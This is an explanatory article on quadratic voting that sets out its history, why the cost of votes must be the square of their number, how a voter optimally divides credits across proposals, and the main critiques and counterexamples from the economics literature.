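# Quadratic voting: how a voter splits votes across proposals

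## What quadratic voting is and where it came from

Quadratic voting is a voting rule that lets each person cast several votes for or against the same proposal and charges her the square of the number she casts. One vote costs 1 unit, two votes cost 4, and three cost 9. The units can be money or voice credits, an artificial currency that organisers usually hand out equally and that can be spent only on votes. A proposal passes if the votes for it outnumber the votes against it. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the rule in 2012 to remedy an old weakness of majority voting.

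A ballot with one vote per person shows which side each voter takes but not how much she cares. In *Voting Squared* (2015), the law professor Posner and the economist Weyl illustrate this with a vote on whether to build a park. Ten thousand residents would gain $100 each from the park, and 11,000 would lose $2 each. The opponents win, so the town forgoes $1,000,000 in gains to avoid $22,000 in losses, leaving it $978,000 worse off than if it had built the park.

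Majority rule can leave every group worse off, even if majorities shift so that today's losers win tomorrow. Posner and Weyl imagine a series of projects in which two groups gain 100 each and a third loses 300, so a majority approves every project. If the three groups take turns losing, each gains 200 and loses 300 over three projects, a net loss of 100.

People have long looked for ways to make votes reflect how much voters care. In Sparta the assembly voted by shouting, while officials shut in a nearby building judged the noise, so a passionate minority could drown out a lukewarm majority. Supermajority rules are cruder, since a two-thirds requirement protects any minority larger than a third, including one that barely cares. Asking people what a proposal is worth to them does not work either, because someone who would pay $10 for a park loses nothing by answering $100. Selling votes at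 a flat price also fails. In an example from The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a vote is worth $2 to one person and $4 to another. If votes sell for $3, the second person may buy many and the first buys none, although she cares half as much and should have half as many. Each additional vote therefore has to cost more than the last. If the total cost is the square of the number of votes bought, people buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake.

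### The price of a vote

| Votes on one proposal | Cost of the last vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 + 7 = 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 16 + 9 = 25 |

Each entry in the middle column is the difference between that row's total and the previous total. For the nth vote, the difference is n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1, so each whole vote costs 2 more than the one before it.

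Under quadratic voting, n votes cost n² dollars in total, but it is easy to charge n² for the nth vote alone by mistake. The economist Steven Levitt did this in an early summary that appears in The Dish's *Buying Votes Directly* (2012). He added 1, 4, 9 and 16 and got $30 for four votes instead of $16. By his method, a hundred votes cost more than $300,000 instead of $10,000. The total cost grows roughly with the cube of the number of votes, which makes it a different voting rule and a much harsher one for people who care a lot.

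Votes need not come in whole numbers. If one vote costs a dollar, a tenth of a vote costs a penny, because the square of one tenth is one hundredth. If a voter who has v votes buys a small further amount h, her total cost rises from v² to (v + h)², an increase of 2vh + h², or 2v + h per vote. As h approaches zero, that price approaches 2v. Economists call this the marginal cost, the price per vote of a very small addition to the votes she has. At three votes it is 6, halfway between the 5 she paid for her third whole vote and the 7 she would pay for a fourth.

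Most of the theory assumes that votes are divisible. The marginal cost is then exactly proportional to the number of votes a person casts, so it is 8 at four votes and 4 at two. With whole votes the proportion is only approximate, because the fourth vote costs 7 and the second costs 3. Divisibility also makes the first small fraction of a vote almost free, so people with faint preferences can register them. If organisers insist on whole votes, taking part costs at least one full unit, and these people may stay out.

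If v votes cost v² credits, then a person who spends c credits on a proposal gets √c votes. *Quadratic Voting*, a short article by Weyl and the statistician Steven Lalley (2018), describes the rule this way, and its pun on "radical" (a root sign, and a far-reaching reform) is deliberate. Spending four times as many credits buys twice as many votes. One person who spends 100 credits has 10 votes, while a hundred people who spend 1 credit each have 100 votes between them. Some organisers find it simpler to explain that voters can put as many credits as they like on each proposal, and the count will use the square roots.

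### Where the rule came from

The idea of squared costs is older than the name "quadratic voting". In the 1960s and 1970s several economists sought a way to get people to reveal how much they value a public good, such as a park or clean air, which everyone shares regardless of who pays for it. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace this search from William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions and find a common principle, that each participant should bear the cost her choice imposes on everybody else. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published a scheme in which, in essence, participants request changes in the amount of a public good and pay a charge that rises with the square of the change. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, in a paper that circulated in 1979 and 1980, replaced the money with points.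 A government proposes amounts of several public goods, and each citizen divides a fixed stock of points among them. Her points move the amount of each good, up or down as she wishes, by the square root of the number she puts on it. The government revises its proposal until the requested changes cancel out. This scheme already uses the arithmetic of quadratic voting, but it sets amounts of public goods, whereas voters far more often face yes-or-no choices.

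Weyl applied the idea to yes-or-no decisions in a 2012 draft titled "Quadratic Vote Buying". The economists Goeree and Zhang independently developed a similar rule, in which voters also buy votes at a quadratic cost. *Electoral Design* (Goeree and Zhang, 2012) is their working paper from July of that year, and *One man, one bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2017) is the final version. Lalley and Weyl say their own first draft circulated slightly before the working paper. Goeree and Zhang's price depends on the number of voters and on how widely their valuations vary, so the organiser has to know both. A valuation is what a voter would give up to get her way. Tideman and Plassmann explain that, with this price, a voter in a very large electorate does best to bid exactly her valuation. Weyl's price is the square of the number of votes, so the organiser needs neither piece of information, but votes are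 then only proportional to valuations. Posner and Weyl introduced the rule to lawyers with an article on corporate governance in 2014 and *Voting Squared* in 2015, and to general readers with the book *Radical Markets* in 2018. They also had a financial interest in the method, having founded a company, Collective Decision Engines, to sell it.

### Three ways of paying

In Weyl's original version, voters pay in dollars and the organiser returns the receipts in equal shares. If a town of 1,000 people collects $10,000, everyone gets $10 back, so a resident who bought three votes for $9 ends up a dollar ahead on the payments whichever side wins. Each refund includes a thousandth of what the voter herself paid, or ten cents on every $100. Goeree and Zhang remove this by refunding to each voter the average of what the others paid. The difference is negligible in a town, but in a committee of three,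 equal shares would return a third of each member's own spending and so make her votes a third cheaper.

The more serious problem with using money is that richer people can afford more votes. Posner and Weyl accept that the rich will pay more than the poor for the same non-financial benefit, because a dollar matters less to them, but argue that the results would still be fairer than under majority rule. Many readers have not been persuaded, which is the main reason later proposals tend to use voice credits instead.

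In Lalley and Weyl's model, each voter has a large stock of credits to use over many decisions, so using credits on a vote today leaves her with less influence later. University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market*, an account of *Radical Markets*, describes people saving credits for the issues they know or care most about. Lalley and Weyl assume that there are so many decisions, each so small, that the value of a saved credit to a voter doesn't depend on how many she uses on the current vote. If that holds, credits can be treated mathematically like money, and the same analysis covers both. The assumption is harder to justify for a voter who expects one future decision to matter more to her than all the others combined.

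In practice, organisers have mostly used a simpler version of quadratic voting. Everyone gets a fixed number of credits for a single session with several proposals on the ballot. The credits have no use outside the session, so a voter who spends them on one proposal gives up only the votes they could have provided on others. Democratic members of the Colorado House of Representatives used this version in April 2019 to rank 107 possible bills. Each member had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four. The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first, with 60 votes.

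### Ten credits, two proposals

Dimitri (2022), in *Quadratic Voting in Blockchain Governance*, considers votes among the users of a blockchain, a ledger that its users maintain jointly. Each user's budget is the currency she has deposited. User X has 10 credits and two proposals to vote on, and she cares more about the first. She casts three votes on the first and one on the second, which uses 3² + 1² = 10 credits.

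If she put all ten credits on the first proposal, the one she cares about most, she would get √10 votes there, or about 3.16. Spending nine credits there instead loses her less than a sixth of a vote, and the remaining credit gives her a whole vote on the other proposal. An even split would give her about 2.24 votes on each, or nearly 4.5 in all. Because the votes on a proposal equal the square root of the credits spent on it, each extra credit adds less than the one before.

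Another user, Y, has only 4 credits, disagrees with X on both proposals and cares only about the second, so Y puts two votes on it. X wins the first proposal by 3 to 0, and Y wins the second by 2 to 1. If both users had instead voted their full deposits on each proposal, X would have won both by 10 to 4. X could also have won both under quadratic voting if she had known Y's plan. By spending her 10 credits on one vote for the first proposal and three for the second, she would have won by 1 to 0 and 3 to 2. X's best split therefore depends on how she expects others to vote as well as on what she wants.

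Mathematicians call her task maximising under a constraint. She wants the greatest expected benefit from the two outcomes, but her credits limit how many votes she can cast. If she casts v₁ votes on the first proposal and v₂ on the second, the limit is v₁² + v₂² ≤ 10. Without this limit, she would cast as many votes as she could on both, because more votes never hurt her. Once she has spent her credits, she can add votes to one proposal only by taking some from the other.

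She can test any split by trying a swap. Starting from three votes and one, she could drop her third vote on the first proposal, which frees 5 credits, and use 3 of them to buy a second vote on the second proposal. She would then have two votes on each and 2 credits left. If that leaves her better off, three and one was not her best split, because no swap within her budget can improve on the best split. A voter who pays in money has no such fixed budget, so she compares the price of each further vote directly with the benefit she expects from it and stops buying when the price is higher.

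## What the voter is assumed to want

To compare ways of splitting her votes, a voter needs a score for each. Economists use her expected utility, which they calculate from what each proposal is worth to her, how her votes change its chance of passing, and what the votes cost.

A voter's valuation of a proposal, written u, is how much more her preferred outcome is worth to her than the other. Suppose a new park is worth 250 credits to a resident, and the parking lot it would replace is worth 50. If the park wins with probability P, she expects 250P + 50(1 − P), or 50 + 200P. Her votes cannot change the 50, so she can ignore it and use u = 200. Someone who prefers the parking lot also has a positive u, but he succeeds if the proposal fails. Dimitri sets the value of the less desirable outcome at zero, so his values already equal u. In Lalley and Weyl's *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*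 (2018), a voter gains a certain amount if her side wins and loses the same amount if it loses, so u here is twice that amount.

Her success probability, P(v), is the chance, as she sees it, of getting her way if she casts v votes. If she pays in money, or in credits that she could keep for later decisions, a split scores

u₁P₁(v₁) + u₂P₂(v₂) + … − (v₁² + v₂² + …).

Suppose the resident thinks the park has a 40% chance without her and that each vote adds 2 percentage points. With no votes, her score is 80. Two votes raise the chance to 44% and the expected gain to 88, and they cost 4, so her score is 84. A third vote would raise the expected gain to 92 and the total cost to 9, for a score of 83, so she stops at two. The formula leaves out her refund from other people's payments because her votes do not affect the refund.

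If her credits expire at the end of the session, there is nothing to subtract. She maximises

u₁P₁(v₁) + u₂P₂(v₂) + …, subject to v₁² + v₂² + … = B,

where B is her budget. Dimitri uses this objective.

If all of a voter's valuations double, her response depends on which of the two objectives she has. A voter who pays in money has reason to buy more votes, because the outcomes matter more to her and the price of votes is unchanged, whereas a voter with a fixed budget ranks every split as before. Votes from a fixed budget can therefore show that she cares twice as much about the park as about the library, but not that she cares more than her neighbour about everything on the ballot.

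### Testing the assumptions

Adding up gains makes sense only if the value of one proposal does not depend on whether another passes. Suppose a town votes separately on a swimming pool in the north and one in the south. A family would gain 100 from either pool alone, but only 10 more from having both. If each pool has an even chance of passing, independent of the other, the sum of the separate gains is 50 + 50 = 100. The family's expected gain is only 77.5, because it gets 100 with probability one half and 110 with probability one quarter. The family also has no single u for the northern pool, which is worth 100 if the southern pool fails and 10 if the southern pool passes. Proposals can also raise each other's value, as with a bridge and its access road, where neither is worth much without the other.

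Subtracting v² means that each credit spent lowers the voter's utility by the same amount. For money, this is reasonable if the sums are small compared with her income. For voice credits, it assumes that many small decisions lie ahead, so that each saved credit keeps the same "continuation value", as Lalley and Weyl call it. Suppose instead that a voter has 12 credits and only one more decision after this one. If she saves them all, she will have √12 votes next time, or about 3.46. Spending her first 3 credits now reduces that number by 0.46, while spending her last 3 reduces it by 1.73. Each credit is worth more to her when she has fewer left, so she is closer to the voter with a fixed budget, except that her budget covers two decisions.

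Both objectives treat votes only as a means to an outcome. A voter who is certain that a proposal will pass should then cast no votes on it, however much she likes it, yet many people would vote anyway. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) adds a term for this. In the notation used here, with its constants rescaled to match, the voter gets an extra benefit of e(x + s/T)uv, where T is the total number of votes cast by everyone. The constant x stands for the satisfaction of casting a vote, and s for the satisfaction of contributing to the published total. The factor e varies from person to person and averages 1. As the electorate grows, the chance that her vote decides the result shrinks towards zero, but x stays the same. If x is above zero, the wish to express oneself will therefore account for most votes in a large enough electorate. People with more at stake would still tend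 to buy more votes, but so would people who enjoy voting more.

Lalley and Weyl also assume that voters are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average gain. With a single proposal and expiring credits, this assumption makes no difference, because there are only two possible outcomes and even the most cautious voter wants the better one to be as likely as possible. With several proposals, it can matter. Suppose two proposals are worth 100 each to a voter, and one split of her votes guarantees her exactly one win while another gives her even odds of winning both or neither. Both splits gain her 100 on average, but a cautious voter prefers the guarantee. Caution also matters when votes cost money. If a rezoning plan would cost a shopkeeper $50,000, cutting its chance from 2% to 1% is worth $500 on average. A shopkeeper whom the plan would ruin might pay much more, just as she pays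 more for fire insurance than she expects to get back.

### How votes change the odds

A voter must assume something about what everyone else will do to estimate her probability of success. The simplest model is a straight line, P(v) = P₀ + pv, where P₀ is the probability without her votes and p, the marginal pivotality, is the increase per extra vote. Lalley and Weyl assume that all voters agree on p and treat it as fixed, much as shoppers treat the price of bread. They credit this "price-taking" assumption to Dennis Mueller (1973) and Charles Laine (1977). Dimitri uses the same line with P₀ = 0. Other voters matter only through p, so she has no reason to react to what any particular rival does. The line can hold only over a limited range of v, since no probability can exceed 1.

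Dimitri also models the voter's success probability as her share of all the votes on the proposal, v/(v + R), where v is the number of votes she casts and R is the number others cast. Dimitri calls this the worst case, because it treats everyone else as an opponent. Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, add the votes that others cast on her side to her own. If others cast b votes in all, and a of those are on her side, her chance is (v + a)/(v + b). Each vote she adds raises this chance by less than the one before, and the chance also depends on how her rivals vote.

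The share formula sets the chance that the voter's side wins equal to its share of the votes, whereas under majority rule the side with more votes always wins. Suppose the others cast 20 votes on her side and 30 against. If she adds 11 votes, her side wins by 31 to 30, but the formula gives it a chance of only 31/61, or 51%. Kovalchuk and colleagues assume the voter knows both of the others' totals, a and b, when she chooses her split. Under majority rule, a voter who knew both totals would buy just enough votes to win, or none at all.

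Majority rule itself produces a smooth curve if she does not know how the others will vote. Let M be the others' margin, meaning their votes on her side minus their votes against it. She wins if M + v is above zero, so P(v) is the probability that M is greater than −v. If M is probably near some central value, P(v) is an S-curve. It rises slowly at first, then steeply where her votes would just close the expected gap, and then slowly again. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, the uncertainty comes from the other voters' valuations. Lalley and Weyl treat these as independent random draws from a distribution that everyone knows, so a voter can work out the odds of each margin without knowing any individual's valuation. They also smooth the result near a tie, so that a side with a tiny majority gets only part of its gain. They suggest that a recount or a coalition deal could have this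 effect.

The table applies the three models to a voter who expects the others to leave her side ten votes short. The line starts at 30% and rises 2 points per vote. The share model uses the others' 20 votes for and 30 against. For the S-curve, M follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −10 and standard deviation 10.

| Her votes | Line | Share of votes | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
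| 0 | 30% | 40% | 16% |
| 5 | 40% | 45% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 60% | 54% | 69% |
| 20 | 70% | 57% | 84% |
| 30 | 90% | 63% | 98% |

All three models give her even odds at ten votes, but they differ on whether more votes are worthwhile. Another 20 votes add 40 percentage points on the line, about 12 in the share model and 48 on the S-curve. On the S-curve, her first five votes also raise her odds less than the next five, so the usual method of finding the best number of votes can pick the wrong one.

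A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, and an ordinary voter in a large electorate moves along only a tiny stretch of the S-curve. If the standard deviation of M is 1,000 votes and she expects a tie, one vote raises her side's chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points, and her tenth vote adds almost exactly as much as her first. This is the best argument for using the linear model in a large electorate, but it does not apply to someone who might buy enough votes to move along most of the curve.

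### Private valuations and common values

Voters have private valuations if each knows only her own and learning the others' would not change hers. For example, a resident may know how much she would dislike the noise from a late-night bar, and hearing that her neighbours don't mind it would not make her dislike it less. It could still change how many votes she casts, because it changes her estimate of how likely her votes are to affect the outcome.

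Lalley and Weyl also assume that valuations are independent, so a voter can't infer anything about other people's valuations from her own. Weyl considers the case where this assumption fails. Opponents of a popular proposal may then take their own dislike as a sign that others dislike it too, and so expect a closer vote than its supporters do. Valuations are still private, but voters no longer agree on p. Dimitri's share model drops a different part of the definition by letting users know each other's valuations, which may be realistic in a small committee whose members know one another.

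With common values, voters want the same thing but have different information about how to get it. If a town has to choose between two flood barrier designs, everyone wants the one that will hold. A resident who favours one design might well switch after learning that most engineers favour the other.

Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025), in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, study quadratic voting in this setting. Their examples come from blockchain platforms, whose users vote on questions such as which assets may back a digital currency. In their model, one of two options is good, and voters gain only if the group picks it. Each voter has a known probability of identifying the good option, called her accuracy, and voters make mistakes independently. They buy whole votes for the option they believe is good, and a tie gives the group the bad option. Benhaim and colleagues compare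 quadratic voting with linear voting, in which v votes cost v.

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and an amateur 75%, and both have u = 20. If the amateur has bought one vote and the expert none, the group chooses correctly 75% of the time. The expert could take control by buying two votes, which would be worth 20 × 0.15 = 3 to her. Two votes cost 2 under linear voting, so she buys them. They cost 4 under quadratic voting, so she leaves the decision to the amateur. The amateur's control is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither voter can gain by changing only her own votes. Both rules also have a better equilibrium, in which the expert buys one vote and the amateur none, so quadratic voting allows the worse outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Benhaim and colleagues find this difference between linear and quadratic voting when the expert's u times her advantage in accuracy is between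 2 and 4.

The two-voter result depends on how the rules treat ties. The online appendix extends it to ties broken by a coin flip, but its own conditions contradict this. With such ties, the expert can buy one vote instead of two, which leaves the decision to chance whenever she and the amateur disagree. The group would then be right 82.5% of the time. That vote is worth 1.5 to her and costs 1 under either rule, so the amateur's control is no longer an equilibrium under either.

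With three voters, high prices can deter an expert from buying extra votes even if a coin toss settles ties. *Study of Nash Equilibria in Blockchain Voting Systems* (Benhaim, 2022) analyses an earlier version of the model in which everyone has to cast at least one vote. Suppose one voter is right 95% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and all have u = 40. If each casts one vote, the majority is right 81.6% of the time. Two more votes would let the expert decide alone, which would be worth 40 × 0.134, or about 5.4, to her. They cost 2 under linear voting and 8 under quadratic voting, so she buys them only under linear voting. If a coin toss settled ties, one extra vote would give her half the benefit, about 2.7, but cost 3 under quadratic voting, so she still wouldn't buy it.

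The choice of price matters less in large groups. Benhaim and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct decision approaches 1 as the group grows, if everyone votes, accuracies stay clearly above one half, and no one can buy more than a fixed number of votes.

None of this contradicts the case for quadratic voting when valuations are private. The aim there is to give people influence in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, and the squared price encourages them to buy votes in that proportion. When voters share a goal, influence should instead depend on how likely each is to be right. In the three-voter example everyone has the same stake, so votes proportional to stakes would give the expert no extra influence, even though the group would do best to let her decide. The counterexamples also involve very small groups, whole votes and publicly known accuracies, whereas the private-value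 theory mostly concerns large electorates and divisible votes. The counterexamples do weaken the case for using quadratic voting on questions that are mainly about facts. Benhaim and colleagues conclude that its advantages in combining preferences "do not readily extend" to such questions.

Weyl is more optimistic and expects quadratic voting to combine information better than one person, one vote in almost any large group whose members have more than a yes-or-no signal. He offers no general proof. The counterexamples don't contradict him, because Benhaim and colleagues compare quadratic voting mainly with linear voting. *Ballot Richness and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory experiments comparing majority voting with continuous voting, whose richer ballot can give better-informed people more say. Continuous voting did better on average,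 though by less than the theory predicted, and moderately informed participants overestimated how much their votes mattered.

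## One proposal: why the best number of votes is proportional to the valuation

Take a voter who faces a single proposal and pays in money, or in credits that she could save for later. If each vote raises her chance of getting her way by p, then v votes add puv to her expected gain and cost her v². She wants to make

puv − v²

as large as possible. A very small further amount of voting brings her pu per vote, however many votes she already has, while its price is 2v per vote and rises as she buys. She should buy more as long as pu is above 2v, and she has gone too far once it is below. At the best number of votes the two are equal:

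pu = 2v, so v = pu/2.

Economists call the first equation the first-order condition. For the resident who gains 200 credits from a park, and whose votes each add 2 percentage points to its chances, pu = 0.02 × 200 = 4. The resident should therefore buy two votes, the same number found by trial and error.

Some rearranging leads to the same answer without calculus:

puv − v² = (pu/2)² − (v − pu/2)².

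The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second reduces the voter's net gain unless v is pu/2. A voter who buys d votes more or fewer than her best number ends up d² credits worse off than she would at that number. The resident, whose best number is two, would therefore lose 1 credit by buying one vote or three. At the best number, a voter's net gain is (pu/2)², which equals what she pays, so she spends half of what her votes are worth to her.

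If organisers sell only whole votes, the nth vote costs 2n − 1, and the voter buys it if pu is at least that much. The number of votes she buys is therefore pu/2 rounded to the nearest whole number. If pu is below 1, she buys none.

The formula holds only if the voter could use her credits for something else. If they expire after this one proposal, she spends her whole budget of B credits on √B votes whether she cares a little or a lot, so her votes show only which side she is on.

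### Adding up the votes

Doubling a voter's valuation doubles her votes. To see what this does to the result, count opponents' valuations and votes as negative. If all N voters have the same p, the total vote is

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N = (p/2)(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N).

Because p is positive, the two totals have the same sign. The proposal therefore passes when its supporters stand to gain more than its opponents stand to lose, and fails when they would gain less. The organiser can tell which is true without knowing p or anyone's valuation.

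Posner and Weyl illustrate this with a group of thirty. Ten people like Anne gain $1,600 each from a project, ten like Bruce lose $800 each, and ten like Carla lose $400 each. Majority rule rejects the project by 20 to 10, although it would leave the group $4,000 better off. Suppose everyone believes that a vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result. A vote is then worth $16 to Anne, $8 to Bruce and $4 to Carla, so they buy eight, four and two votes respectively, and the project passes by 80 to 60. Everyone gets a refund of $28, which is more than the $4 Carla spent on votes, but she still ends up $376 worse off.

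The votes reveal only the ratios of valuations. If John buys sixteen votes for $256 and Sue buys eight for $64, John has twice as much at stake as Sue, but the project is not worth $256 to him. If each vote had a 1% chance of changing the outcome, the project would be worth $3,200 to him and $1,600 to her. Posner and Weyl also draw the argument as a graph, with a curve for the cost v² and a straight line for each person's expected benefit. The best number of votes is where the line is farthest above the curve. The two cross at twice that number, where the voter would break even.

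Dimitri correctly describes the earlier theory as one with a constant marginal probability, which the straight lines represent. Posner and Weyl's argument does not use the share-of-votes model that Dimitri and Kovalchuk and colleagues use, and in that model the best number of votes is not proportional to the valuation. For example, if others cast 10 votes, a voter who casts v votes has a v/(v + 10) chance of winning. Setting her marginal gain equal to 2v, she buys one vote if her valuation u is 24.2 and two if it is 57.6, so her valuation must be about 2.4 times as large for her to double her votes.

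Posner and Weyl say that the result also depends on everyone perceiving the same p, which they expect to be nearly true in large groups and less so in small ones. Game theory is needed to determine whether the result holds when every voter acts on it at once.

### Why the price has to be quadratic

In their 2018 article *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl prove that a pricing rule is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic. They call a rule robustly optimal if the total vote has the same sign as the total of the valuations for every positive p, every number of voters and every list of valuations. The theorem covers every rule that is smooth, charges the same for votes on either side, and has a marginal price that never falls as a voter buys more. Cubic prices and prices that rise more gently than a square therefore do not meet this standard.

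Suppose v votes cost v to the power a, where a is greater than 1. The marginal price is then avᵃ⁻¹, and the voter sets it equal to pu:

pu = avᵃ⁻¹, so v = (pu/a)^(1/(a − 1)).

(Lalley and Weyl's u is half as large, so their version has 2p instead of p.) Since p and a are the same for everyone, votes are proportional to u^(1/(a − 1)). That exponent is 1 only if a = 2. With a cubic price (a = 3), the exponent is ½, so votes are proportional to the square root of the valuation. If a = 1.5, the exponent is 2, so votes are proportional to the square of the valuation.

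Two small votes show how other pricing rules can give the wrong result. In the first, one voter gains 8 from a proposal and two others lose 3 each. The gains exceed the losses by 2, so the proposal should pass. Leaving out the common factor, quadratic pricing produces 8 votes for and 6 against, so the proposal passes. Cubic pricing produces √8, or 2.83, votes for and 2√3, or 3.46, against, so it fails. In the second vote, one voter gains 8 and five lose 2 each, so the proposal should fail. It does fail under quadratic pricing, with 8 votes for and 10 against. But if the price is the number of votes raised to the power 1.5, the proposal passes with 64 votes for and 5 × 4 = 20 against.

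| Cost of v votes | Votes of someone who cares twice as much | +8 against two at −3 (should pass) | +8 against five at −2 (should fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.1 | 1,024 times as many | passes | passes (wrong) |
| v^1.5 | 4 times as many | passes | passes (wrong) |
| v² | twice as many | passes | fails |
| v³ | 1.41 times as many | fails (wrong) | fails |
| v¹¹ | 1.07 times as many | fails (wrong) | fails |

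If the cost of votes is the number of votes raised to a power below 2, people who care a lot get too much weight. If the power is above 2, the number of people on each side gets too much weight. These rules sometimes give the right result, but each has cases that it gets wrong for every value of p.

The theorem covers more than powers, as a balanced vote shows. If one voter would gain 6 from a proposal and two others would lose 2 and 4, the gains and losses cancel out, so the votes must too. Otherwise, a slight change in one valuation would give one side more at stake while the other side still had more votes. A voter with 6 at stake must therefore buy as many votes as voters with 2 and 4 at stake buy together. The same must hold for any two valuations and their sum, and if votes rise with the valuation, this is possible only if they are proportional to it. The marginal price must then be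 proportional to the number of votes, which makes the total price proportional to the square of that number.

The cost of v votes can be any multiple of v². If it is 3v², everyone buys a third as many votes and the result is the same. The argument therefore still holds with equal refunds, even in a committee of three, where they make votes a third cheaper. If all three members have the same p, each then buys 1.5 times as many votes as she would without refunds.

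At one extreme, as a falls towards 1, the power rule approaches a flat price per vote, and the exponent 1/(a − 1) grows without limit. At a = 1.01 the exponent is 100, and a voter who cares 10% more than her neighbour buys nearly 14,000 times as many votes. In the limit, the voter who cares most decides the outcome alone. In Posner and Weyl's example, votes cost $1 and each adds one percentage point to a project's chances of success. Someone who would gain $1,000 from the project buys many votes, while people who would lose $50 each buy none. She wins even against twenty-one of them, although they lose more in total than she gains.

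As the power a grows, the exponent falls towards zero and differences in valuation matter less and less. When a is 11, someone who cares a thousand times as much buys only twice as many votes. Fractions of a vote then cost almost nothing and anything much above one vote is prohibitively expensive, so everyone who has a preference buys about one vote, as in ordinary majority voting. Lalley and Weyl therefore see the quadratic rule as an optimal point between dictatorship and majority rule.

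### Why would anyone vote?

In a large electorate, p is so small that the formula gives a best number of votes close to zero. Posner and Weyl's example illustrates this. In 2008 California voters approved Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, by 52% to 48%. Posner and Weyl set aside the supporters and opponents who would cancel each other out. They suppose that the remaining supporters, 8% of the population, would have paid $6,000 each for the ban, and that the remaining opponents, 4%, would have paid $20,000 each to stop it. If a vote has a one in a thousand chance of changing the result, each supporter buys three votes and each opponent buys ten. For every hundred people, the opponents cast 40 votes and the supporters 24, so the opponents win.

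A chance of one in a thousand is far too high for an electorate of millions. At one in a million, a supporter buys 0.003 votes and an opponent 0.01. The opponents win by the same ratio, but each spends a hundredth of a cent on votes worth two hundredths of a cent to her, a gain too small to justify the trouble of reading the ballot paper.

A fixed cost of taking part, k, is easy to add to the formula. Since a voter's net gain from her best purchase is v², she takes part only if v² is at least k, or v is at least √k. Those who take part buy as many votes as before. Those who drop out have little at stake, so a proposal that hurts many people slightly and helps a few greatly has an unfair advantage.

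Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, illustrate this with 200 people who would each lose $1.01 from a proposal and one who would gain $100. If each vote has a 1 in 25 chance of changing the outcome, the opponents buy about 0.02 votes each, or 4.04 in total, and defeat the supporter, who buys two. If voting also costs each person $1 in time and trouble, the supporter wins. Goodman and Porter argue that one person, one vote would still reject the proposal, because each opponent's loss exceeds the cost of voting by a cent. This is mistaken, because an opponent pays the dollar for certain but has only a 1 in 25 chance of preventing the loss. An ordinary vote is therefore worth about 4 cents to her, and she stays at home under either rule.

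The objection still holds in a narrower form. Under quadratic voting, an opponent's best purchase leaves her only 0.04 cents better off, so any inconvenience equivalent to between 0.04 and 4 cents keeps her away from a quadratic vote but not from an ordinary one. Small inconveniences matter more under quadratic voting because people with weak preferences buy only a small fraction of a vote.

People do vote in large elections, so they must have reasons other than affecting the result. Louis Kaplow and Scott Duke Kominers argued in 2017 that a theory of voters who care only about the result is therefore a poor guide to how people would use quadratic voting. Some might buy one vote out of habit. In the California example, one such person would count for as much as a hundred opponents of the ban who followed the formula. If everybody bought one vote, quadratic voting would become majority voting.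 A movement that could persuade its members to buy five votes instead of one would gain an advantage unrelated to what they have at stake. Under majority rule, it could only get more of them to turn out.

The best reply is that other motives, such as the satisfaction of voting in Weyl's model, need not bias the result. If they lead each voter to buy a multiple of pu/2 that is unrelated to her valuation or her side, the multiples largely average out in a big electorate, and the side with more at stake still tends to win unless the stakes are nearly equal. Lalley and Weyl report that votes in the laboratory have generally been proportional to valuations, with some noise. On this account, though, something other than p drives most of the voting. The reply also fails where one side is better organised or fonder of voting than the other, which is the case Kaplow and Kominers worry about most.

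### When voters disagree about p

If voters have different values of p, each buys votes equal to half of her own pu, and the total no longer has to match the sum of the valuations. Suppose supporters of a proposal would gain $100,000 in total and opponents would lose $60,000. If supporters put the chance of deciding the result at one in a million and opponents put it at two in a million, supporters buy 0.05 votes in total and opponents buy 0.06, so the proposal fails. Goodman and Porter point out that opponents who perceive twice the chance that supporters do can defeat any proposal whose benefits are less than twice its costs.

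Disagreement within each side does not by itself make the result wrong. The result is right whenever the average p is the same on both sides, with more weight given to people who have more at stake. Random errors in a large electorate will roughly meet this condition, but Goodman and Porter expect errors that differ between the sides, because people get much of their information from interest groups, which have a strong incentive to tell their members that the race is close.

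To measure the damage, Goodman and Porter switch from yes-or-no votes to a model in which political pressure sets the level of public spending. They calculate a loss of 50 cents for every dollar spent if opponents exert twice as much effort per dollar at stake as supporters, and a loss of a dollar if opponents exert three times as much. The second figure does not follow from their formula, which gives two dollars. The formula is also an approximation, and the exact losses under the demand curve they assume are about 39 cents and $1.30. More importantly, the twofold gap is an assumption. They say in a note that they chose their values "for visual effect", so the calculation shows how much loss a gap would cause but not how large real gaps are.

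Disagreement can also arise without any lobbying. Posner and Weyl imagine a small group in which several moderate voters face one extreme voter on the other side. Only she knows how much she cares. If she has more at stake than all of them together, she expects to win easily, sees little chance of a tie and buys too few votes. The result then leans towards the majority, though less than it would under majority rule. If she has less at stake than they do together, they expect an easy win and buy few votes, while she knows that the contest is closer than they think and may buy enough to beat them.

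In large groups, the corresponding worry is that supporters of the likely loser expect a closer race than supporters of the favourite and so buy more votes for the same stakes. This effect limits itself, because if it made the underdog the likely winner, the underdog's supporters would lose their reason for buying more. Lalley and Weyl cite Weyl's calculations that uncertainty about other people's valuations rarely causes more than a very small loss. Those calculations do not cover interest groups that mislead their members, so they answer only part of Goodman and Porter's objection.

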